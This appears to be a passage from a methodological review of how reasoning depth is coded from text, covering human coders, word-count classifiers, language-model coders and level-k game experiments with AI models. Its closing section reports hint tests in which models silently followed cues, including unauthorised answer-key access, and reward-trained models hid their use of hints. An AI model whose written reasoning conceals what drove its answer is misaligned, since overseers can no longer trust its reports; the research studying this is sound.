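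The "naive" group may also include people who understood the game and were passing the time. Each second has a 1 in 180 chance of determining the payment, so a silly number costs at most about six cents per second in expected winnings. Someone who clicks on 51 numbers in three minutes could be confused or just bored. Agranov and colleagues note that their results also hold with a cutoff of 60 or 90 seconds, which makes an early misunderstanding a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out boredom.

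Recording provisional choices did not noticeably change what people chose. In two control groups, one of 66 students with 30 seconds and one of 62 with 180 seconds, only the final number counted. Their final choices were statistically indistinguishable from the provisional choices at the same times. This also suggests that the low stakes per second had little effect on the overall distribution of choices, even if they affected individual students.

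Provisional choices don't show why a player changed numbers. A move from 50 to 33 to 22 looks like two steps of reasoning, and probably is if there are long pauses between the choices. A move from 70 to 33 could be one step of reasoning from 50, even though the player never selected 50, or a switch to a favourite number. Thinking aloud could distinguish these cases, but combining the two methods would reveal little if talking changed the timing of the choices. The players who were not naive lowered their numbers substantially over the three minutes, so a player's level depends partly on how much time the experimenter allows. Thinking aloud usually slows people down, so a talking group and a silent group with the same short deadline may reach different levels even if they reason in the same way.

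## Who assigns the level: trained coders, word counts and language models

A text-based level is a reader's judgement of how many steps of reasoning a text contains, and another reader may judge differently. Coding is reliable if different coders assign the same level to the same text, and valid if that level is the one at which the player reasoned. If Ines chooses her lucky number but explains it as "two thirds of 50", every coder will probably assign level 1. Their coding would be reliable but not valid, because she didn't choose her number by that reasoning.

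### How far coders agree

In *Strategic Thinking*, Penczynski (2015) measured agreement in hide-and-seek, a game he also used to study persuasion. The treasure is hidden in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A. Hiders who avoid B because they expect seekers to go straight for it have taken one step of strategic reasoning.

Other messages are harder to code. One hider suggested the B because the other team "will think that we have hidden it behind an 'a' block". This hider predicts what the seekers expect, which takes two steps, so the lower bound is 2. The coders set the upper bound at 3, presumably because the hider also called the B obvious. The seekers might then expect an A because they think hiders are avoiding the obvious box, which would add a step.

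Two coders assigned the levels, and six more coded the same messages individually. The table shows how many messages all eight coders agreed on, how many seven agreed on, and so on.

| Most coders giving the same level | Messages, lower bound | Messages, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42 | 24 |
| 7 | 19 | 22 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 or fewer | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 99 | 101 |

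At least five of the eight coders gave the same lower bound for 88 percent of the messages and the same upper bound for 78 percent. But five out of eight is a lenient standard. The counts imply that two randomly chosen coders would agree on the lower bound for 71 to 75 percent of the messages and on the upper bound for only 58 to 65 percent.

Some of that agreement is luck, since most messages fall into two or three levels. The usual correction is

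$$\frac{A-C}{1-C},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ the agreement expected by chance. In the final coding of this game, 37 players had a lower bound of 0, 38 had 1, 20 had 2 and two had more. Coders who assigned levels at random in these proportions would agree about 34 percent of the time. With $A = 0.73$, the corrected agreement is about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing groups, but leaves a lot of doubt about individual players.

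Coders without a background in economics can reach similar levels of agreement. In 2016, Eich and Penczynski had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, classify 78 messages 43 times each. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, report that on average 33 of the 43 classifications (77 percent) gave a message exactly the same level. In the hide-and-seek game, on average 83 percent of the eight coders agreed on the lower bound and 75 percent on the upper bound. The comparison is only rough because the messages came from different games.

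### What happens to disputed messages

Published agreement rates often include a second round, in which coders see each other's answers. Van Elten and Penczynski studied games in which two teams earn money only if both choose the same option. Two coders classified 851 messages from 142 students on five criteria, including the two bounds. They agreed on 60 percent of the classifications at first, and only this rate measures how often two people independently reach the same reading. The rate rose to 82 percent after each coder had seen the other's answers and could revise their own. A third coder later worked through the messages, and the rate for all three was 75 percent.

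Even that figure might be too high, because the first two coders received three cents for each initial classification that matched the other's. They could therefore try to guess each other's answers instead of following the instructions. Van Elten and Penczynski reply that coders can base such a guess only on their own reading, and that studies with other forms of payment found similar initial agreement. The reply is reasonable, but two coders could still settle on the same shortcut without communicating, such as giving longer messages higher levels.

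In the hide-and-seek study, Penczynski handled the remaining disagreements between coders by keeping the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds. If one coder reads a message as level 1 and the other as level 2, the player gets a range from 1 to 2. Van Elten and Penczynski applied the same rule to three coders, and 43 percent of their messages ended up with a range instead of a single level. Under this rule, an extra coder can widen a range but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with different numbers of coders are not directly comparable.

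The alternative is to drop a disputed classification, as Van Elten and Penczynski did when two coders named different starting points for a player's reasoning. This is riskier if most disputes concern the deepest reasoners, as they did in Capra's think-aloud experiment, because leaving those players out would make the group's reasoning look shallower than it was.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

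Coders can agree because they share an everyday understanding of a text, even if it differs from the definition they are supposed to apply. Çelebi and Penczynski (2025), in *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*, describe an example from Houser and Xiao. Coders classified 38 messages as promises or empty talk under two sets of instructions. One set counted a message as a promise if it "certainly" met one of two conditions, and the other if it "probably" did. The two sets of classifications should have differed, but they were almost identical, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94. People whom Houser and Xiao paid to match one another's answers reacted much more to a similar change, and the agreement between their two sets was only 0.54. The regular coders seem to have relied on their own idea of a promise. Coders who assign levels could likewise agree on which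 messages sound clever without counting the steps of reasoning.

Coding errors sometimes come from the definition of a level, and more coders with the same instructions would repeat them. In one of the coordination games, both teams earn the same amount whether they meet on X or on Y, and 96 percent of students suggested X. Coders gave level 0 to a student who wrote "X because it is in first place", because the message describes no response to another player. But this student may have picked X because the other team would notice it too. Economists call this team reasoning, in which a player looks for a rule that would work if everyone followed it. Van Elten and Penczynski acknowledge that coding team reasoning as level 0 probably exaggerates the number of non-strategic players.

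### Counting words

A program that assigns levels applies the same rule to every message and can code far more messages than two human coders can. Penczynski (2019), in *Using machine learning for communication classification*, tested how much of the human coding a program could reproduce from word counts alone. He used 176 messages, 78 from the beauty contest and 98 from the hide-and-seek game.

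The program discards most of what a coder would look for. It ignores grammar and word order, so it treats "I think they will guess" and "they will think I guess" as identical, although the second describes an opponent who is thinking about the writer. Penczynski also removed very common words, numbers from 0 to 100 and terms such as "two-thirds". He reduced words to their stems and dropped those that appeared fewer than five times, which left 98.

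Penczynski then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might split the messages by whether they contain "think", split each group again by whether they contain "guess", and assign a level to each of the four resulting groups. The forest has 500 trees, each grown with some randomness. The regression version predicts the average of the trees' levels, and the classification version predicts the most common one. To test the forest on messages outside its training data, Penczynski split the data into ten equal parts and predicted the levels in each part with a forest trained on the other nine.

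The regression version placed 105 of the 176 messages (60 percent) at the level people had assigned, and the classification version placed 91 (52 percent). The forest did far worse when Penczynski shuffled the levels in the training data. But 76 of the messages were at level 1, so assigning level 1 to every message would match people's coding 43 percent of the time. Penczynski repeated the test on two larger sets of messages, where the same comparison gives mixed results.

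| Messages from | Number | Regression | Classification | Always guessing the most common level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty contest and hide-and-seek | 176 | 60% | 52% | 43% |
| A game of learning from earlier players' choices | 348 | 63% | 69% | 66% |
| Coordination games | 851 | 63% | 67% | 50% |

In the learning game, two thirds of the players were at level 2, and the forest barely improved on giving that answer to everyone.

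The errors were largest for the deepest reasoners. In the first set, the forest never predicted a level above 2, so it misclassified all 15 messages at level 3 or 4. Its averages for whole groups were more accurate. Human coders found an average level of 0.27 in the coordination game with equal payoffs and 1.03 in a version with slightly unequal payoffs, while the forest's averages were 0.26 and 0.78. A researcher using the forest would have correctly concluded which game prompts deeper reasoning, but underestimated the difference by about a third.

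Penczynski also reports that the single word "think" accounts for about 48 percent of the variation in level in the first set. The rule behind this figure is

$$\text{predicted level} = 0.85 \times \text{number of times "think" appears}.$$

The 48 percent overstates how well the word predicts the level, because the rule has no constant term and the calculation therefore measures variation from a level of 0 instead of from the average level. On that scale, predicting the average of 1.2 for every message would score about 65 percent. The ordinary correlation between the word and the level was 0.40 in the messages used to fit the rule and 0.55 in the others, which corresponds to 16 and 30 percent of the variation. The word is still a useful clue, because people who pick at random tend to write "just" or "guess", while those who predict what others will do often introduce the prediction with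 "I think".

### Language models as coders

A language model can process the whole message, including numbers and word order, without needing hundreds of coded examples. Çelebi and Penczynski gave GPT-4 the instructions human coders had used, a description of the game and a fixed answer format. They tested it on 493 messages from a jury voting game and on the 851 messages from the coordination games.

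| Instructions to GPT-4 | Jury game | Coordination games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding criteria only | 80% | 66% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 80% | 67% |
| With the coded examples from the original instructions | 84% | 71% |
| With both | 91% | 71% |

The third row is closest to what the human coders saw. The examples helped in both games, but step-by-step reasoning helped only in the jury game, and only when combined with the examples.

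The two columns use different scores. In the jury game, each message has a single level, and the score is the share of messages on which GPT-4 and the human coders agree. In the coordination games, each message has a lower and an upper bound, and the score is the number of levels the two ranges share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the human range is 1 to 2 and GPT-4's is 2 to 3, they share one level out of three, so the score is one third. The coordination task is probably also harder, because coders must consider up to five steps and two different kinds of starting point.

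For the same reason, GPT-4's 71 percent can't be compared directly with the random forest's 67 percent on these messages, which is the share of exact matches on the lower bound. The forest also needed several hundred coded messages for training, whereas GPT-4 had five examples. Neither program can match every coder on every message, because the coders sometimes disagree with each other.

GPT-4 followed the definition of a promise more closely than Houser and Xiao's coders did. When Çelebi and Penczynski changed "certainly" to "probably" in the definition, the number of messages GPT-4 classified as promises rose from 23 to 27 out of 38. With the older GPT-3.5, it rose only from 35 to 36. In the jury game, adding the coded examples helped GPT-4 but reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70 to 65 percent. A prompt that works with one model therefore needs to be tested again with another.

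The paper dates from November 2025, but both models are versions from November 2023. Current models are much more capable and would probably match the human levels more often, though we can't tell from these figures how much more often. Cost was already low, at $3.40 for GPT-4 to code 100 of the coordination messages with step-by-step reasoning. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest using human coders mainly to check a random sample.

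### Style cues in text from a language model

All these tests used messages written by people, and Penczynski trained his forest only on such messages. Researchers who study depth of reasoning in language models need to code text written by a model. Word counts will probably work badly on that text, though this is an inference from how the method works.

A student who picks a lucky number has little reason to write "I think the others will", so the phrase helps separate strategic players from the rest. A language model's style comes from its training, and it may write "I think the other players will" in almost every answer, including one where it repeats a remembered 33. It also tends to write more than a student in a laboratory. Penczynski's one-word rule would put a text that uses "think" six times at level 5, whatever the argument. A model trained to answer briefly could do the same calculation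 without using the word and be placed at level 0. Two models might therefore differ in measured depth only because they write differently.

Training the forest on coded text from one model might correct this for that model, but the next version may write differently. A language model used as a coder is less vulnerable to this problem because it can follow the argument itself. It could still assign too high a level to a fluent text that mentions "level-2 players" without working out what they would do. Zhang and Sarkar use a language model to read other models' reasoning, but have it extract only the move predicted for the opponent.

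Researchers can test any coder for this weakness by rewriting a text in a different style while keeping every step, and then deleting one step while keeping the style. The assigned level should stay the same after the first change and fall after the second.

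## Four games that compare a model's written belief with its move

Zhang and Sarkar use only the prediction of the opponent's move from a model's text, and compare the level that prediction implies with the level of the model's own move. The comparison works only in games where each move belongs to a single level.

### Games in which every level plays a different move

A game is distinguishable up to level $K$ if no two levels from 0 to $K$ play the same move:

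$$a_i \neq a_j \quad \text{for all } 0 \le i < j \le K.$$

A negotiation game that other researchers had used to test language models fails this condition at level 2. Two players divide a pool of items. Each claims a bundle, and they receive their bundles only if the pool can cover both. Suppose the pool contains five books and three hats, and a level-0 player claims four books and one hat. A level-1 player who values every item claims whatever is left, which is one book and two hats. A level-2 player's best reply to that claim is again four books and one hat. In general, if the pool is $q$ and the level-0 claim is $s$, level 1 claims $q-s$ and level 2 claims $q-(q-s)=s$. A researcher who sees only the claim cannot tell level 2 from level 0, whatever the items are worth.

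Zhang and Sarkar changed the payoffs of three known games and built a fourth to keep the levels apart.

| Game | Rules | Moves from level 0 to level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 | Request 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for asking exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10. Both players pay their bids, the higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
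| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20. Both demands pay in full if they total at most 20. Otherwise the lower one pays 80 percent and the other nothing, and equal demands pay nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, 20 |

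In the first three games, a model can find the move for a high level without working through the levels below it. Once it finds that the best reply to 70 is 68, it can subtract 2 from 70 nine times to reach the level-9 move of 52.

This shortcut fails in the ring. A level-$k$ player there expects both neighbours to choose the same number $c$, and has three options worth comparing. Choosing $c-3$ earns $c+7$. Choosing $c+7$ earns $c+10$, but is possible only if $c$ is 13 or less. Choosing 20 earns at least 20. If the neighbours choose 20, the best reply is 17, which earns 27. The best reply to 17 is 14, and the best reply to 14 is 11, which earns 21. But if the neighbours choose 11, choosing 8 earns 18, choosing 20 earns 20, and choosing 18 earns 21. The level-4 choice is therefore 18. The choices at the next five levels are 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and the sequence then returns to 20.

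A model that kept subtracting 3 would choose 8 at level 4. Because 8 is not the correct move at any level, the researchers would not mistake this error for reasoning at another level. The ring distinguishes levels only up to 9, because 20 is the move for both level 0 and level 10. Zhang and Sarkar exclude trials in which 20 was the level-10 answer from their accuracy figures.

### Agreement between the two levels

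Suppose a model plays the modified 11–20 game against a level-5 opponent. The sequence of choices counts down from 70, so the opponent should choose 60. The best reply is 58, which pays $58+24=82$, while 59 pays 67 and 70 pays 70. If the model writes that it expects 60 and then chooses 58, its text-based level is one more than the level of 60, or $5+1=6$. Its choice-based level is the position of 58 in the sequence, also 6.

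Suppose another model miscounts, predicts 62 and chooses 60. Both of its levels are 5, so they agree even though its prediction about its opponent was wrong.

This happens because the two levels agree exactly when the move is a best response to the stated belief. Let $b$ be the move the model expects and $m$ the move it makes. Suppose each appears exactly once in the sequence, with $b=a_j$, $m=a_i$ and $j \le 9$. Then the text-based level is $j+1$ and the choice-based level is $i$.

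- If the levels agree, then $i=j+1$, so $m=a_{j+1}$. By the construction of the sequence, this is the best response to $a_j$, which is $b$.
- If $m$ is the best response to $b$, then $m=a_{j+1}$, because each move in these sequences has only one best response. No other level plays $a_{j+1}$, so $i=j+1$ and the levels agree.

The equivalence fails at the end of the sequence. In the modified 11–20 game, a player who expects the opponent to choose 50 does best by choosing 70. The belief gives a text-based level of 11, and the move gives a choice-based level of 0. In the ring game, a belief or move of 20 has no single level, so the comparison excludes it.

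Agreement therefore tests only the last step, from 60 to 58. The model may have reached 60 by working through five levels, by calculating $70-2\times5$, or by guessing. It may also have chosen 58 first and written the belief to justify it. Zhang and Sarkar list agreement between levels and best responses to stated beliefs as separate measures, but in trials like these a high score on one guarantees a high score on the other.

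They also collect the run of numbers that a model writes for successive levels, which is better evidence of iteration. For the level-5 opponent, a complete run is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60. It has six numbers, matching the target level, and all five steps are best responses. A model that stops at 62 gets every step right but takes one too few.

A written run still doesn't prove that the model worked out each best response, because in three of the games the model could have produced it by adding or subtracting a constant. The ring is more informative because its sequence has no constant step. Even in the ring, the model may not have used the written steps to choose its move.

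A single language model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the judge and extracted the numbers from the texts. Its input included the rules and the reasoning but not the target level or the submitted move. It had to supply an exact quotation for every number, and a program checked each quotation against the text. This protects against a judge that rewards fluent writing, but it doesn't fully hide the move, because the reasoning often names it. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models under test, and any systematic misreading would affect all the text-based levels. Zhang and Sarkar also point out that the measured agreement is probably too high, because they compare levels only when both numbers match exactly one level, which removes confused texts more often than clear ones.

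### When models know the opponent's level

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct move was at a target level one above it, from 1 to 10. Each model played 20 trials at each level of each game. The table shows the percentage of correct moves, with the percentage within one level of the target in brackets.

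| Model | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |

The ring results make it unlikely that simple extrapolation explains most of this success. A model that always subtracted 3 would score 33 percent, because it would be right at target levels 1 to 3 and wrong at the other six. Qwen and DeepSeek scored about 86 percent. Sonnet's score of 41 percent was closer to 33, but it must have been making a different mistake. Continued subtraction would have produced numbers that belong to no level, and 98 percent of Sonnet's moves were within one level of the target.

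Sonnet was mostly correct up to target level 4 and played one level too low at higher levels. A model that always did this would score 40 percent in the first three games and 44 percent in the ring. The average text-based and choice-based levels were almost the same throughout, so Sonnet usually expected too low a move and gave the best reply to it. Its written runs contained few incorrect steps but were too short.

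The shortfall begins at level 4, where the wording of the prompt also changes. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt describes the opponent's reasoning in ordinary language. A level-2 opponent, for example, assumes that the player is "a basic strategist" who responds to naive players. From level 4, the prompt gives the level as a number, explains that each level best-responds to the one below, and describes level 0. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth.

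The pattern suggests that Sonnet miscounted rather than reached its limit. Its moves kept rising with the target, one level behind, whereas a limit of four steps should have held them at level 4. Describing a level-3 opponent by number, or a level-4 opponent in ordinary language, would test this. Gemma's errors at target levels 9 and 10 look more like a capacity limit.

This condition provides little evidence of the level at which a model would act if it had to judge the opponent for itself. The prompt supplies the starting point and the number of levels, so the results measure whether a model can carry out the steps on request. The prompt also includes an instruction to "think step by step" and show all reasoning, and models might write shorter runs, or none at all, without it. The reasoning settings also differed, because the researchers requested default reasoning effort for Gemma and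 Qwen but left Sonnet and DeepSeek on their providers' defaults. Sonnet's lower scores are therefore weak evidence that it is the worst strategic reasoner of the four.

### When models see 30 past moves

In the other condition, the prompt didn't describe the opponent. The model could instead look up 30 moves from the opponent's earlier games. To generate the moves of an opponent at level 1 or above, Zhang and Sarkar used the rule

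$$P(s) \propto \exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{u(s,a_{k-1})-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right),$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest payoffs available against $a_{k-1}$. The most likely move is always the level-$k$ move. The precision $\lambda$ determines how often the opponent plays it, and the researchers set it to 1, 3 or 10. At precision 1 and 3, accuracy fell and the two levels no longer matched. At precision 10, the two levels followed the target closely except at target levels 1 and 10.

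The results at target level 10 look like a clear case of models failing to act on their beliefs. In the modified 11–20 game, the opponent usually plays 52, and the researchers count only 50 as correct. The models identified the opponent almost exactly but chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default.

A calculation that does not appear in their paper gives a different picture. The opponent is at level 9 and responds to an expected 54. A request of 52 pays 76 against 54, and the worst request, 50, pays 50, so the payoffs span 26 points. At precision 10, a request with payoff $u$ is therefore $\exp(-10(76-u)/26)$ times as likely as 52. This factor is about 0.10 for a request of 70 and 0.07 for 69. Over all 21 possible requests the factors add up to about 1.314, so the opponent plays 52 with probability $1/1.314 \approx 0.761$, 70 with probability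 0.076, and 69 with probability 0.052. The expected payoffs are

$$
\begin{aligned}
u(50) &\approx 50 + 24 \times 0.761 \approx 68.3,\\
u(70) &= 70,\\
u(68) &\approx 68 + 24 \times 0.076 + 8 \times 0.052 \approx 70.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The move that counts as correct has a lower payoff than the move the models usually chose. 68 is the best move by a small margin, and the researchers would classify it as level 1.

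The models saw a sample of 30 moves, not these probabilities. A player who takes the sample at face value should prefer 50 to 70 only if at least 26 of the 30 moves, or more than five sixths, are 52. About 12 percent of samples would contain that many. Repeated trials shared a history, so the particular samples used matter a great deal. Zhang and Sarkar have released them with their logs.

The scoring treats a choice of 70 here as an error at level 0. If a model chose 70 while expecting 52, its text-based level would be 10, ten above the level of its choice. Suppose, though, that the model had written that 52 was likely but not certain enough to give up a guaranteed 70. Its move would then fit its belief well, and the large difference would arise only because the text-based level uses a single expected move.

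The appendix describes a more suitable test. When a text gives several possible opponent moves, the researchers use the likelihoods expressed in the text to check whether the submitted move has the highest expected payoff. A choice of 70 could pass this test, although an answer only slightly worse than the best one would still fail. The levels and the accuracy scores do not account for these likelihoods. The models may have chosen 70 out of habit rather than by weighing the risk correctly, but the 64 trials are not good evidence that they failed to use their beliefs.

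The same problem affects the auction at target levels 2 to 9, where the best bid is one higher than the bid the researchers count as correct. For example, an opponent at level 5 bids 5 about 63 percent of the time, 6 about 23 percent and 7 about 9 percent. A bid of 6 counts as correct and earns 3.0 on average, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9 because it also beats an opponent's bid of 6. At target level 10, a bid of 10 is still best, with an expected payoff of 0.48, compared with 0.21 for a bid of 0.

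The gap is larger in the demand game. A level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41 percent of the time, because slightly lower demands earn almost as much. The supposedly correct reply of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

At target level 1, Zhang and Sarkar draw the opponent's history at random from all the available moves. In all four games, the reply they count as correct differs from the best reply to random play. In the auction, for example, they count a bid of 1 as correct, but it earns 0.6 while a bid of 10 earns 1.5. They interpret moves well beyond level 1 as too much iteration, but a high bid in the auction is a sensible reply to random play.

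The next table compares the models with a player who always makes the move with the highest expected payoff at precision 10.

| Game | Target levels at which the "correct" move pays most | Score of a player who always makes the best-paying move | Scores of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 | 2 to 9 | 80% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 10 | 10% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | none | 0% | 0.5–2.5% |
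| Ring (target levels 1 to 9) | 2, 7, 8 and 9 | 44% | 55–66% |

A player who maximized its payoff would be within one level of the target in 90 percent of auction trials, and the models were in 78 to 90 percent. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply, and unevenly across games, when models learn from an opponent's moves. Much of that unevenness would appear even if the models chose perfectly, because the scoring treats a noisy opponent as predictable.

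Similar totals don't prove that the models chose well. In the demand game, a player who picked badly could also score close to zero. In the ring, the models beat the best-paying player's score, so they must sometimes have replied to the most common move when choosing 20 paid more. A fairer score would be the expected payoff of each submitted move against the history the model saw.

### Trials that mention the opponent's reasoning

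The judge also identified texts that described the opponent as reasoning about the model's own choice. When models were given only the past moves, these texts were associated with higher accuracy.

| Model | Share of texts that mention the opponent's reasoning | Accuracy with the mention | Accuracy without it | Overall accuracy (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% | about 21% |
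| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% | about 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | about 18% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% | about 18% |

Zhang and Sarkar say that this kind of reasoning substantially improves performance, and that better models use it more often. The table doesn't support the second claim. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the two accuracy figures, weighted by how often each kind of text occurred. Sonnet, which mentioned the opponent's reasoning least, had the highest average.

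The first claim needs an experiment, because the models determined which trials contained a mention. They may have mentioned the opponent's reasoning more often when the past moves formed an obvious pattern, which would also have made the answer easier to find. The scoring may also contribute, because treating the opponent as a strict level-$k$ player leads to the move the researchers count as correct, while weighing all 30 moves by their frequency may lead to a move with a higher payoff that they count as wrong.

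### Beliefs and moves in other experiments

Earlier experiments found that language models often failed to use correct predictions. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played a game with two options for each player. One option always gave the opponent a higher payoff, so the opponent's move was easy to predict. When the researchers asked only for the best move, GPT-4 was right in at most 10 percent of trials. When they first asked it to predict the opponent's move, its prediction was right at least 95 percent of the time, but its own move was right only 60 to 75 percent of the time. When they supplied the prediction themselves, GPT-4 always made the right move.

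The models made two kinds of errors. Sometimes a model ignored its own prediction and chose the option with the higher average payoff. At other times, more often with GPT-4, it changed its prediction while choosing. A researcher who records only the earlier prediction would see a mismatch in both cases, although in the second the move might have been the best response to the revised prediction.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar gap in a repeated game where two players prefer different outcomes but both gain from coordinating. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate between the options, but it kept choosing its own favourite. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

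A newer model also chooses better when researchers give it a correct belief about its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 percent of the decisions examined, and in 96.3 percent when the researchers supplied the belief. The increase doesn't measure how often the model failed to use its own beliefs, because a supplied belief also corrects wrong predictions.

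In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how much models lose by not acting on their beliefs. In repeated games with two options, they asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for a move and, separately, for an estimate of the opponent's strategy. They also trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to estimate that strategy from the model's internal activity just before it chose. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Best responses to the stated estimates would also have earned higher payoffs.

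Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes' estimates with the stated ones in five tasks, and the probes' were more accurate in four. A model's text can therefore leave out information about the opponent that the model holds internally. But a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use to choose its move.

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for a move in small card, dice and board games and then, in a separate prompt that did not show the move, for a belief about the opponent's hidden information. The models' moves were best responses to those beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with the 36 to 38 percent expected from random moves. In the games where each model's moves mostly responded to the situation, agreement was four percentage points below chance for OLMo, 17 points above for Mistral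 and 19 points above for Qwen.

The margins for Qwen and Mistral are similar to the 21 points above chance that Alempaki and colleagues found for people. The games differ too much to rank people against models, but the results show why any rate of agreement should be reported with its chance level. Kingston and colleagues also warn that they told models in the belief prompt that the opponent could not be exploited, but did not mention the opponent's skill in the move prompt. Some mismatches may therefore come from models answering questions about two different opponents.

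A model can also make a good move without a correct belief about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used probes to follow a model's beliefs about its opponent while the model wrote out its reasoning. In most of the games, the model was more likely to make the best move when it had identified the opponent correctly. But against an opponent who moved at random, it identified the opponent correctly only 26 percent of the time and still gave the best move a probability of 87 percent, because defecting was the best reply in any case.

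The close agreement that Zhang and Sarkar found is probably due largely to how they collected the beliefs. Their models wrote down an expected move and could then calculate a reply in the same text. Sobotka and colleagues asked for a single letter, and Kingston and colleagues used separate prompts. The models and games also differed, so the format is not the only possible explanation. A direct test would use the ring game with the same models and compare beliefs written before the move with beliefs from a separate prompt. If agreement fell sharply with the separate prompt, the original agreement would mostly show that a model can reply to a number it has just written.

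## Tests of whether written reasoning produced the answer

A model's written reasoning can match its move without having produced it, so researchers test for a causal link by changing either the question or the reasoning. In a hint test, they add a cue to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. This can reveal that the text leaves out a cause of the answer. In an intervention test, they change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too, which can reveal whether the text was a cause.

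### Adding a hint to the question

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a hint test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. For example, the prompt may claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced the answer.
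4. Another language model reads the chain of thought behind each influenced answer and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate, which Young calls the faithfulness rate, is

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{influenced answers}}.$$

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too. Their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and never mentioned the pattern, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment never mentioned position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

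In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length disclose their use of hints. They used six kinds of hint: a suggested answer, a claim that the model had given the answer before, a visual mark beside the correct option in the examples, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message about unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Models that learned in further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2 percent of the time.

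Young used the same six kinds of hint with more explicit wording and found higher rates, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The next table compares two ways of judging the same texts for five kinds of hint. It omits the visual hint because that hint changed too few answers.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure rate, keyword search and panel of three models |
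| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The hint giving the professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. The keyword search counted any text that mentioned what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is harder to tell. For example, a text might mention the professor, work through the chemistry and arrive at the professor's answer, and a reader could reasonably classify it as depending on the hint or not.

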